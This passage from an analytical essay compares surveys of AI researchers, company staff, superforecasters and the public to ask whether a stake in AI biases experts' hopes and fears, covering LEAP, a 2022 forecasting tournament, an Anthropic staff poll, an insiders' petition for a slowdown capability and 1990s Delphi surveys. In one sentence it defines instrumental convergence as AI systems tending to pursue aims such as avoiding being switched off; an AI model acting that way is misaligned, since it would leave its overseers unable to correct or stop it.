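The UCL survey suggests that researchers and the public largely agree about AI's risks, while the Aachen study suggests that researchers see less risk than the public does. Both results can be true because UCL asked which harms AI could cause, and the Aachen team asked how large the risk was. Two people can agree that AI spreads false information and helps criminals but disagree about how serious those harms are.

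The word "personally" in the Aachen question may explain much of the remaining gap. A young academic who works on AI is probably less likely to lose a job to it than the average German adult, and better able to spot a fake video. They could correctly report a low personal risk and still be as worried as anyone about the risk to society. In Pew's survey, too, experts were about as worried as the public about false information and biased decisions but much less worried about job losses. The Aachen ratings of risk to society would be a better test. They closely followed the ratings of personal risk, so they may well show a gap too.

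Recruitment could also have made the two results differ. If worried researchers were especially willing to answer questions from a centre for responsible innovation, the UCL survey would hide a real difference in perceived risk. The Aachen study would exaggerate such a difference if the team's project partners were especially keen on AI. Neither survey allows an estimate of these effects.

The UCL survey, the survey by Bao and colleagues, and the Aachen study all found that researchers expected more benefits from AI than the public did. In the Aachen study, benefits accounted for most of the gap in the value the two groups assigned to AI. A general liking for AI could explain the Aachen ratings, but it does not explain the other two surveys well. Researchers' knowledge of what AI can do is consistent with all three, and so is a professional habit of focusing on the benefits of their own work.

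### Doubts about scaling

Researchers don't always favour their field's boldest claims. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025), and 475 people responded. Academics made up 67% of them and corporate researchers 19%, and about 20% were students. In the best-known result, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Leading AI companies were then spending heavily on scaling, so people who wanted to promote their industry would have been unlikely to give this answer. Asked to choose, 77% also preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

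However, doubt about scaling can serve a researcher's interests. If bigger models were enough, the companies with the most computers could succeed without many academics' methods. Among respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, an older approach based on explicit rules and logic. Many of the doubters may have been defending their own part of the field against another. A survey that asked only about "AI" would not reveal this kind of loyalty.

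Respondents also chose which topics to answer, which adds a second round of self-selection. For example, *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter of the report chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, found that 79% of those who answered its questions disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matched reality. But only 36% of the sample answered them, and people annoyed by hype had the most reason to do so. If everyone who skipped the topic thought perceptions were accurate, 28% of the sample would disagree. The chapter warns about this bias.

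The 76% figure also concerns what a method can achieve, and someone can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI while expecting present-day AI to do a great deal of good. The figure dates from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that many respondents may have changed their minds. It is still useful evidence about bias because it shows that AI researchers can be more sceptical than the companies that hope to hire them.

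## AI experts compared with skilled forecasters who have no stake

If experts are hopeful about AI because they have a stake in it, well-informed people with no stake should be less hopeful. Superforecasters come close to this description. They earned the title by making unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world politics, and few work on AI. But they are good at finding and weighing evidence, and their reputations depend on being right, however AI turns out.

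The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has put questions about AI to both AI experts and skilled forecasters, first in a 2022 tournament and since June 2025 in a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

### How LEAP found and kept its members

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it listed highly cited AI authors, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists took part, with participation ranging from 3.5% of the industry list to 11% of the policy list. Invitees could also recommend others. After three surveys the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees,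 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so more than half of its experts didn't build AI for a living.

| Group | Members | Source | Pay per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | Lists of prominent people, plus referrals | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment, a forecasting company | $83 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

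Members can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. The number of experts who completed the survey fell 23% from the first month to the second, but only 4% from the second to the third.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Both imbalances probably made the panel more pessimistic. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed.

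### What the panel expected in spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. Superforecasters were 28 points above the public, which we would not expect if a stake in AI explained the experts' whole lead over the public.

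It is less certain that superforecasters were more hopeful than experts. The published percentages are consistent with 37 of 53 superforecasters being hopeful. With so few superforecasters, and probably a little over 200 experts, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the two groups may have been equally hopeful. But if a simple self-interest explanation were right, superforecasters would be clearly less hopeful than experts, and the margin of error allows them to be at most about two points less hopeful.

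The institute's summary gives only one figure for all experts, so AI researchers and company employees might have been more hopeful than that figure suggests, with the economists and policy specialists, who have less to gain from AI, lowering the average. LEAP gives its four kinds of expert equal weight, so if the economists and policy specialists had averaged 45%, the AI researchers and company employees would have averaged 70%, the same as the superforecasters. For the AI researchers and company employees to have been ten points more hopeful than the superforecasters, the economists and policy specialists would have had to average about 35%, well below the public.

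The experts had mixed views of AI. Although 72.7% thought it would make people better at solving problems, 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The latter share was almost as high among the public (66.7%) but lower among superforecasters (50.9%).

Experts and superforecasters, the two more hopeful groups, also expected more harm than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the next survey, in which members estimated the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The median expert saw a 10% chance that, if AI advanced rapidly by 2030, it would cause a catastrophe this century that killed more than a tenth of humanity.

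A survey about benefits followed that summer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. But most groups expected life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat until 2040, at about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, however fast AI advanced. People trying to promote AI would probably have predicted that it would make people more satisfied too. These answers look more like a belief that AI will have large effects, both good and bad, with the good ones more likely to prevail.

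### Do superforecasters really have no stake?

Superforecasters may own shares in AI companies, and LEAP's published results don't include participants' investments. By 2026, anyone with a pension invested heavily in US shares had some financial stake in AI. But investments could save the self-interest explanation only if superforecasters had about as much at stake as people who earn their living from AI, which seems unlikely for most of them.

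Some skilled forecasters have a professional stake in AI. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, has been working with Preseen, which makes AI forecasting systems. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that such systems now perform almost as well as the best people. A forecaster could make money from these systems or lose work to them, so the stake doesn't only encourage optimism about AI. Good Judgment, whose business is human forecasting, maintains that the best approach combines superforecasters with AI. When the institute used "bullish" to summarise superforecasters' views on how soon AI would beat them, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report was much more nuanced.

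Selection is a more serious problem. Non-response was low, with 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited taking part, but they had already chosen to spend their free time making numerical forecasts online, and people who enjoy that may well like technology more than most people do. If they are also mostly men, as LEAP's experts are, that could raise their figure further, because men were more hopeful than women in Pew's survey. Superforecasters and AI experts might be hopeful because they are the same sort of people, rather than because they know something the public doesn't. So the spring survey is good evidence that self-interest isn't the main reason experts are hopeful, but much weaker evidence that they are hopeful because of what they know.

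### Two publics, 25 points apart

Only 17% of Pew's public expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of LEAP's. The experts in the two surveys were almost equally hopeful, even though Pew's were mostly academics and students and LEAP's included many economists and policy specialists. As a result, the gap depends almost entirely on which public one uses:

| | Pew's public (17%) | LEAP's public (42%) |
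|---|---|---|
| Pew's experts (56%) | 39 points | 14 points |
| LEAP's experts (57.5%) | 40.5 points | 15.5 points |

Pew asked its question in 2024 and LEAP in 2026, but the timing can't explain the difference, because other Pew surveys suggest that the public became slightly more negative in between.

The answer options might explain part of the difference between the surveys. McClain and colleagues let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, or that they weren't sure, and many did. The institute's summary doesn't list LEAP's other options. Suppose LEAP had offered no middle answer, and the people in Pew's survey who didn't take a side had split in the same proportions as those who did. Pew's public would then have been 33% positive, still nine points below LEAP's, and its experts would have been 79% positive, far above LEAP's 57.5%. A difference in options would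 therefore have to raise the public's figure while leaving the experts' unchanged.

That leaves recruitment as the most likely explanation. Pew recruits its panel by sending letters to randomly chosen homes. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who take online surveys for money and had stood out for their effort in projects lasting several weeks. Murphy and colleagues weighted the sample to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party, but weighting can't remove the differences between people who enjoy long forecasting surveys and people who would never start one.

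The members of the public in LEAP had also been answering questions about AI for months, and may have become more hopeful by learning about it. This is hard to check because no earlier answer to the same question was published. The institute did ask twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, which gives no sign that the surveys taught them much about AI. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

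LEAP's public sample is a poor guide to what Americans think, but it might be a better comparison than Pew's for finding out why experts are hopeful, because its members are willing to think about AI for half an hour. If so, well over half of Pew's 39-point gap would come from the difference between people who engage with such questions and people who don't, and would have little to do with expertise or a stake in AI.

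### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months to estimate the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

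The experts were also more worried about extinction from any cause. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The organisers had hoped that debate and prizes for good forecasts would bring the groups together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that this didn't happen.

If working on AI made people play down its dangers, the AI experts should have given a lower estimate of the risk than the forecasters. But the tournament recruited experts on threats to humanity, a field that mostly attracts worried people. If they had a stake, it was in the danger being real. Recruiting from that field could produce the whole difference even if nobody's judgment was biased.

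Part of the difference may also come from how people use small numbers. In another of its studies, the institute found that the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was one in 15 million when people answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so the gap between an AI expert's 3% and a superforecaster's 0.38% may overstate how much their beliefs differ.

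In 2026 about 70% of superforecasters thought the overall effect of AI would be good, even though they had come to expect rapid progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert expected. In 2022 superforecasters had expected AI to advance slowly, which could have made them less afraid of it then, but that doesn't explain their hopefulness in 2026.

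### Who has been right about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. For the four about AI's performance on difficult tests, the table shows the probability (%) each group had given to what actually happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
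| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off. If the experts had exaggerated to promote their field, they would have overestimated AI.

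Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the tournament's questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Optimism among specialists about their own field, regardless of the evidence, would produce this pattern, but two fields are too few to establish that such optimism exists. Over all the resolved questions, experts in their own subjects and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

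An earlier test had a similar result. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI researchers and superforecasters guessed too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

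LEAP's experts have made the same kind of error. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although on a small set of problems.

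People who expect very rapid progress have done better at forecasting AI test results. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad for humanity. Their median forecasts were very close on two of five AI tests and fairly close on two more. Their forecasts of developments outside the laboratory were less accurate. They predicted that three leading AI companies would be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

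These comparisons don't show who is right about AI's value. The tournament allowed a small check, in which the institute compared the accuracy of members' near-term forecasts with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation.

### A forecast reported as a probability

The institute wanted forecasts it could score, which also led to a mistake in reporting them. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred, so an opinion about which one is coming can't be scored. The institute instead asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, and the first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance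 of rapid progress.

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The difference could be large here. Suppose an expert sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is

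$$0.10 \times 80 + 0.90 \times 15 = 21.5$$

This expert would answer 21.5%, more than twice the chance they actually gave to rapid progress. Nobody knows how many members answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability instead.

The institute corrected the report and the post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question, arguing that it can be used to reward accurate answers and that the panel's collective verdict may be more reliable than any one member's. Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for less. The institute replied that members only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could choose "slow".

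The dispute concerned how fast AI will advance, so it doesn't affect the finding that superforecasters were at least about as hopeful as experts. That finding comes from a direct question about respondents' own opinions, which nobody could misread as a request to forecast votes. But an opinion about whether AI's effects will be good is very hard to score. LEAP's prizes give its members a reason to be careful when predicting test scores, but presumably gave them no reason to be careful when answering this question.

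## Employees of AI companies compared with outsiders

Superforecasters have little stake in AI, yet in the 2026 panel they were about as hopeful as the experts, or more so. If self-interest explains the experts' hope, employees of AI companies, who have the largest stake, should be more hopeful than equally informed outsiders.

### Forecasts of growth and jobs

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compare how five groups answered the same questions about the US economy: employees of AI companies, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. The groups answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The team picked the company employees at random from research and engineering staff at companies that had trained the largest AI models, companies whose models led public rankings, and heavily funded AI start-ups. The policy researchers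 worked at US think tanks and similar organisations. Most of the economists had published on AI, growth or technological change, or belonged to leading departments. The team recruited superforecasters through earlier contacts and the public through an online survey platform.

| Group | Final sample | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | $100 an hour |
| AI company employees | 27 | $100 an hour |
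| AI policy researchers | 25 | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | 38 | $60 an hour |
| Public | 401 | $30 or $40 in total |

The survey took eight hours on average, which few people would devote to a subject that doesn't interest them. The team contacted 4,866 economists, employees and policy researchers, of whom 147 finished (3%), and it later removed 26 who didn't meet its definitions. AI company employees were the hardest to recruit. Only 30 of roughly 2,200 finished (about 1.4%), perhaps because many such employees earn more than $100 an hour. Their answers are therefore very weak evidence of what AI company employees in general think.

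For most results, the paper combines employees and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts", so only about half of the people in that column of the next table work for an AI company. The table gives median forecasts in percent. Growth is the yearly average over five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

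| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Growth, 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Growth, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
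| Participation, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |

When the AI experts relied on their own views of how AI would develop, they expected the same growth in 2030 as the economists and superforecasters did, and only half a point more in 2050. In the rapid scenario, which holds beliefs about AI's capabilities roughly equal, the AI experts' forecast for 2050 was 1.8 points higher than the economists'. This larger gap comes from what the AI experts think capable AI would do to the economy, rather than from expecting better AI.

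A gap of that size could just about be due to chance, because the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 3.1% to 10%. But Karger and colleagues also report how members of LEAP answered the same question in February 2026. The median was 6.0% among company employees and policy researchers, 5.5% among computer scientists (a separate group from the company employees), and 4.0% among economists. The answers therefore seem to depend more on people's field than on whether they work for a company, with those who study the technology expecting more growth than those who study economies.

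The AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists did, but worse outcomes for workers and the typical household. In the rapid scenario, they expected that in 2050 unemployment would be 8% (economists 6%), workers would receive 40% of economic output (economists 45%), and the typical household would earn $95,000 a year (economists $100,000). Someone trying to make the industry look good would be unlikely to forecast faster growth but lower household income. No group expected AI to change Americans' average satisfaction with their lives by much.

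Karger and colleagues corrected for non-response only among the economists, because the other groups were too small to weight. The economists who took part were younger, less cited, more often male and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their responses by experience and continent. Weighting made the growth forecasts somewhat more cautious and the participation forecasts more extreme, with the largest changes in the long-run participation figures. The AI experts, who have the largest stake, were among the uncorrected groups, so their results describe only the 52 who took part.

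### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A much larger sample of employees comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, with US adults. According to Junghwan Park's Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll in August 2026, while the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 adults from an online panel.

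| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

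Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will do next. The format of the surveys can't explain much of this disagreement. Staff had no "don't know" option, while between 12% and 21% of the public chose it, depending on the question, and the analysis excludes them. Counting those people as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%, which widens the gap. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure was 44%, still less than half the staff's.

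The answers about people's own work are harder to compare because the two groups do different work. Much of what Anthropic's staff do happens on a computer, where AI is strongest. A nurse and a programmer could agree about AI and still give very different answers. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have this problem because it is about the same event for everyone.

Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The staff's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the public's implied 5.4%. Some reports have presented these figures as forecasts, but they come from the model, and Anthropic's staff did not say they expected 17.1% growth. When Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth directly, the public's median for 2030 was 2.4%. People asked directly may stay too close to past growth rates,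 which that survey displayed prominently, or the model may predict too much growth from modest beliefs about AI.

When an AI company surveys its own staff, employees may hesitate to say that its product will disappoint, even in a poll. A finding that they expect AI to do most of their work is also good publicity for the company. In research on its own engineers, Anthropic acknowledged that they have early access to the newest tools and work in a fairly stable field. It published the results because it thought they might indicate how AI will affect everyone else.

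Sacher and colleagues similarly attribute the gap in expectations to the staff's greater experience of what AI can do. They may well be right, but testing this would require outsiders with the same experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% already report time savings as large as those of most Anthropic staff. If experience explains the gap, these adults should expect nearly as much from AI by 2030 as the staff do. If they answer like the rest of the public, the staff's stake or the kind of person who joins an AI company becomes a likelier explanation.

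### Expecting more power and expecting more good

Nearly all of these questions are about how powerful AI will be. The survey's best evidence about value comes from its questions on unemployment, and there the staff do not seem hopeful. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while the public expected 8%.

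Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. This is a useful test of motivated reasoning, because employees who believed in powerful AI but wanted to think well of the industry could easily suppose that AI will take over old tasks while new jobs appear elsewhere. If they had reasoned this way, AI company employees would have expected less unemployment than members of the public with the same view of their own jobs. They apparently didn't, so their stake doesn't seem to have made them expect less of this particular harm.

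The public's answers may even fit its own beliefs less well than employees' answers fit theirs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts the unemployment rate implied by the typical American's answers about AI at around 5%, three percentage points below the rate in the DoNews report. Members of the public may fear job losses for reasons largely unrelated to how capable they think AI will be, or the company's model may overstate how easily people would find new work.

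Someone who expects 12% unemployment may still think AI is good overall, because they also expect cures for diseases and generous support for people without work. Company experts were slightly more hopeful than university experts in Pew's survey, so a modest difference in optimism about AI's value may exist at Anthropic too. But Anthropic's survey shows a very large difference in how powerful people expect AI to become, along with more worry about jobs.

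Owning shares in their employer could still have biased the employees' answers. Shares in an AI company are worth most if AI can do most of the world's work, so employees who own them are tempted to overestimate what AI will be able to do. The share price depends much less on whether AI doing that work is good for other people. This bias would make employees expect both larger benefits and larger harms.

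Severin Field and two colleagues found a similar division when they interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 about AI that improves itself by automating AI research. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive progress. The company researchers' work with unreleased models is a reason to trust them, but they would also profit from such progress. The academics have an opposing interest, because university laboratories would be less needed if AI companies' systems did the research.

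The division was mainly about how far and how fast self-improvement would go. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if all five others worked at companies, many of the company researchers must have feared what their employers were trying to build. The proportions mean little in a sample of 25 people chosen by the interviewers, but Anthropic's poll shows the same combination of strong belief in AI's power and fear of it.

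### Stakes that favour pessimism

AI safety researchers have a stake too, because their grants, jobs and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously. If advanced AI were proved easy to control, many of them would have to find another subject. When the evidence is unclear, they can lean toward believing that AI is dangerous, just as engineers can lean toward trusting their product.

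Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts in academia, industry and AI safety shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a stake in AI from those of knowledge. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas.

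Field suggests that some experts aren't worried partly because they don't know the arguments. This is plausible, since few people fear a problem that nobody has explained to them. But the survey's terms come from AI safety research, and people who chose to work in that area would know the terms and be worried even if the arguments were bad. A survey of astrologers and astronomers would likewise find that those who believed least in astrology knew the fewest of its technical terms. Testing whether the arguments persuade people would require explaining them to a random half of the unworried experts and surveying both halves again some months later.

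Safety researchers could account for the whole 78% only if they made up most of the sample. If they were a quarter of the respondents and all agreed, 71% of the others must have agreed too. Agreement among the others would fall below half only if safety researchers made up more than 56% of the sample. The statement is also mild, since someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still want researchers to be concerned about it.

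Safety researchers and company employees have opposite interests in whether people think AI is dangerous, but they share an interest in people thinking it is powerful. A harmless technology with modest effects would need neither large investments nor a field devoted to preventing disaster. In a survey that includes both groups, their biases about AI's value may partly cancel, while any biases about its power will add up. Agreement between these opposed groups that AI will transform the world is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

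There are reasons not to put too much weight on this stake. Many safety researchers have skills that AI companies pay for, so those who stay at universities or charities give up money. Their choice is good evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are right. Others work on safety at the companies and own company shares, so they have a professional interest in alarm and a financial interest in reassurance. A pollster who asks respondents only for their employer would group them with the engineers.

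### Insiders who asked for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, many people in AI companies publicly asked for the power to slow the technology down, which few would want if self-interest determined their views. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

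The number of signatures rose after the launch to 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later to 1,324, according to Willison. As thezvi points out, the signatories ask for preparations, not for a change in the pace of development now. The statement also describes the option of buying time as something the world may need in order "to realize AI's potential". An employee could sign it while expecting AI to be very good on balance, so the signatures are evidence of perceived risk but little evidence of how the signatories would have answered Pew's question.

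Nor was signing clearly against the employees' interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown may become necessary but that no company can afford to slow down alone. The name comes from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better for the company:

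| | Other company slows down | Other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

Each company is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. Both would get 3 if both slowed down, but neither can reach that outcome without some assurance that the other will slow down too. A government that could enforce a joint slowdown would make both companies better off, so their employees could support it for entirely selfish reasons.

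However, the numbers in the first column and the second row depend on beliefs about danger. A company that saw no danger in racing might value a joint slowdown at less than 2, because the slowdown would delay everybody's products. That company would then have no reason to ask for enforcement. Most plausible reasons for preferring the joint slowdown therefore involve some real worry, but a company in the lead might like rules that keep its rivals from catching up, and one spending too much on computers might welcome an excuse to spend less. Executives are more likely to have these last two motives than ordinary engineers, who would bear part of any fall in the share price and have little say in strategy.

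Social pressure for or against signing probably varied by company. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the first day, when 867 people had signed by name and 267, almost a quarter of the total, had signed anonymously. The anonymous signatories gained no reputation for being responsible, so vanity can't explain why they signed, and some may have feared their managers' reaction. At Anthropic, employees may have found it awkward not to sign because their chief executive had.

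The statement fits with the distrust of companies that Pew Research Center found among some company experts in 2024. It can't show whether that distrust has spread, because the signatories chose themselves and a petition records only support. If 20,000 people had been free to sign, the 1,324 signatures would show that at least 6.6% supported the request, but the true share could be as high as 100%. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or agreed but preferred to stay out of public arguments.

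Still, the signatures disprove the simplest version of the self-interest account, in which a large stake in AI keeps a person from seeing its dangers. More than a thousand people with such a stake saw enough danger to ask a government for restraints on AI. A stake may still make employees somewhat less worried than they would otherwise be, but no petition could test that. Testing it would require an outside body to run a confidential survey of a random sample of employees at several companies. The survey would need to include a question about AI's overall effects in the same words Pew used for the public, and to record how much company stock each respondent holds.

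## German, Austrian and British technology forecasts of the 1990s

Government surveys of technology experts in the 1990s asked respondents how well they knew each topic, which surveys of AI experts rarely do. The Austrian economist Gunther Tichy used two of these government surveys to compare top specialists with people who knew less about the same technologies. He concluded in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) that the specialists were too optimistic, and that those who worked in business were the most optimistic.

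### How a Delphi survey works

The surveys used the Delphi method, named after the Greek oracle. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe it as a procedure in which anonymous panellists answer over several rounds, and the average of their final answers counts as the group's judgment. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed it in the 1950s. The first experiment, in 1948, had been an attempt to predict the winners of horse races, according to Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*.

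In a national technology survey, the organisers list possible developments, such as an HIV vaccine, and ask experts how important each one is, when it will happen and what obstacles it faces. They then send the same questions again with a summary of the group's answers, and each expert can revise their own. People change their minds more easily on paper than in front of colleagues. Most organisers stop after two rounds because later rounds seldom improve the forecasts.

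Answers usually converge in the second round, but that doesn't make them right. Kuwahara and colleagues warn that people who are unsure tend to adopt the majority's view, and that group pressure plays a part. The change in answers can still make a panel more cautious. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that the expected date moved two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics in a recent Japanese survey.

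Participants also grade their own knowledge of each topic. Aichholzer (2002), in *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi*, explains that foresight studies usually ask for this because "expert" is a loose term. Researchers can use the grades to compare the answers of top experts with those of relative outsiders, and the same person can be in both groups. A battery chemist, for example, might claim excellent knowledge of one energy topic and very little of the next. This overlap means that differences in sex, age or temperament can explain less of the gap between the groups' answers than they can when experts are compared with the public. They may still explain some of it, because a confident person may both claim more knowledge and expect things to go well.

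### The German and Austrian surveys

Germany's research ministry commissioned the 1993 survey, which was largely a translation of Japan's fifth national survey and covered 1,146 topics in 16 fields. The organisers had no mailing list from earlier surveys and were often unsure of people's specialities, so they sent 6,627 questionnaires to 3,534 people. The first round had 1,056 respondents and the second had 857, or 24% of those invited. In Japan, where the organisers could start from the previous survey's respondents, 72% completed both rounds. Germans who received two questionnaires presumably returned the one closest to their own work, which would favour people with a stake in the topics.

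Companies employed 41% of the German respondents and universities 38%, and 81% worked in research and development. The second round averaged about 54 people per field, ranging from 22 in particle physics to 146 in energy, where the organisers had also approached two professional groups. Many topics can therefore have had only a handful of top experts, so comparing respondents by their level of knowledge is reliable only when many topics are combined.

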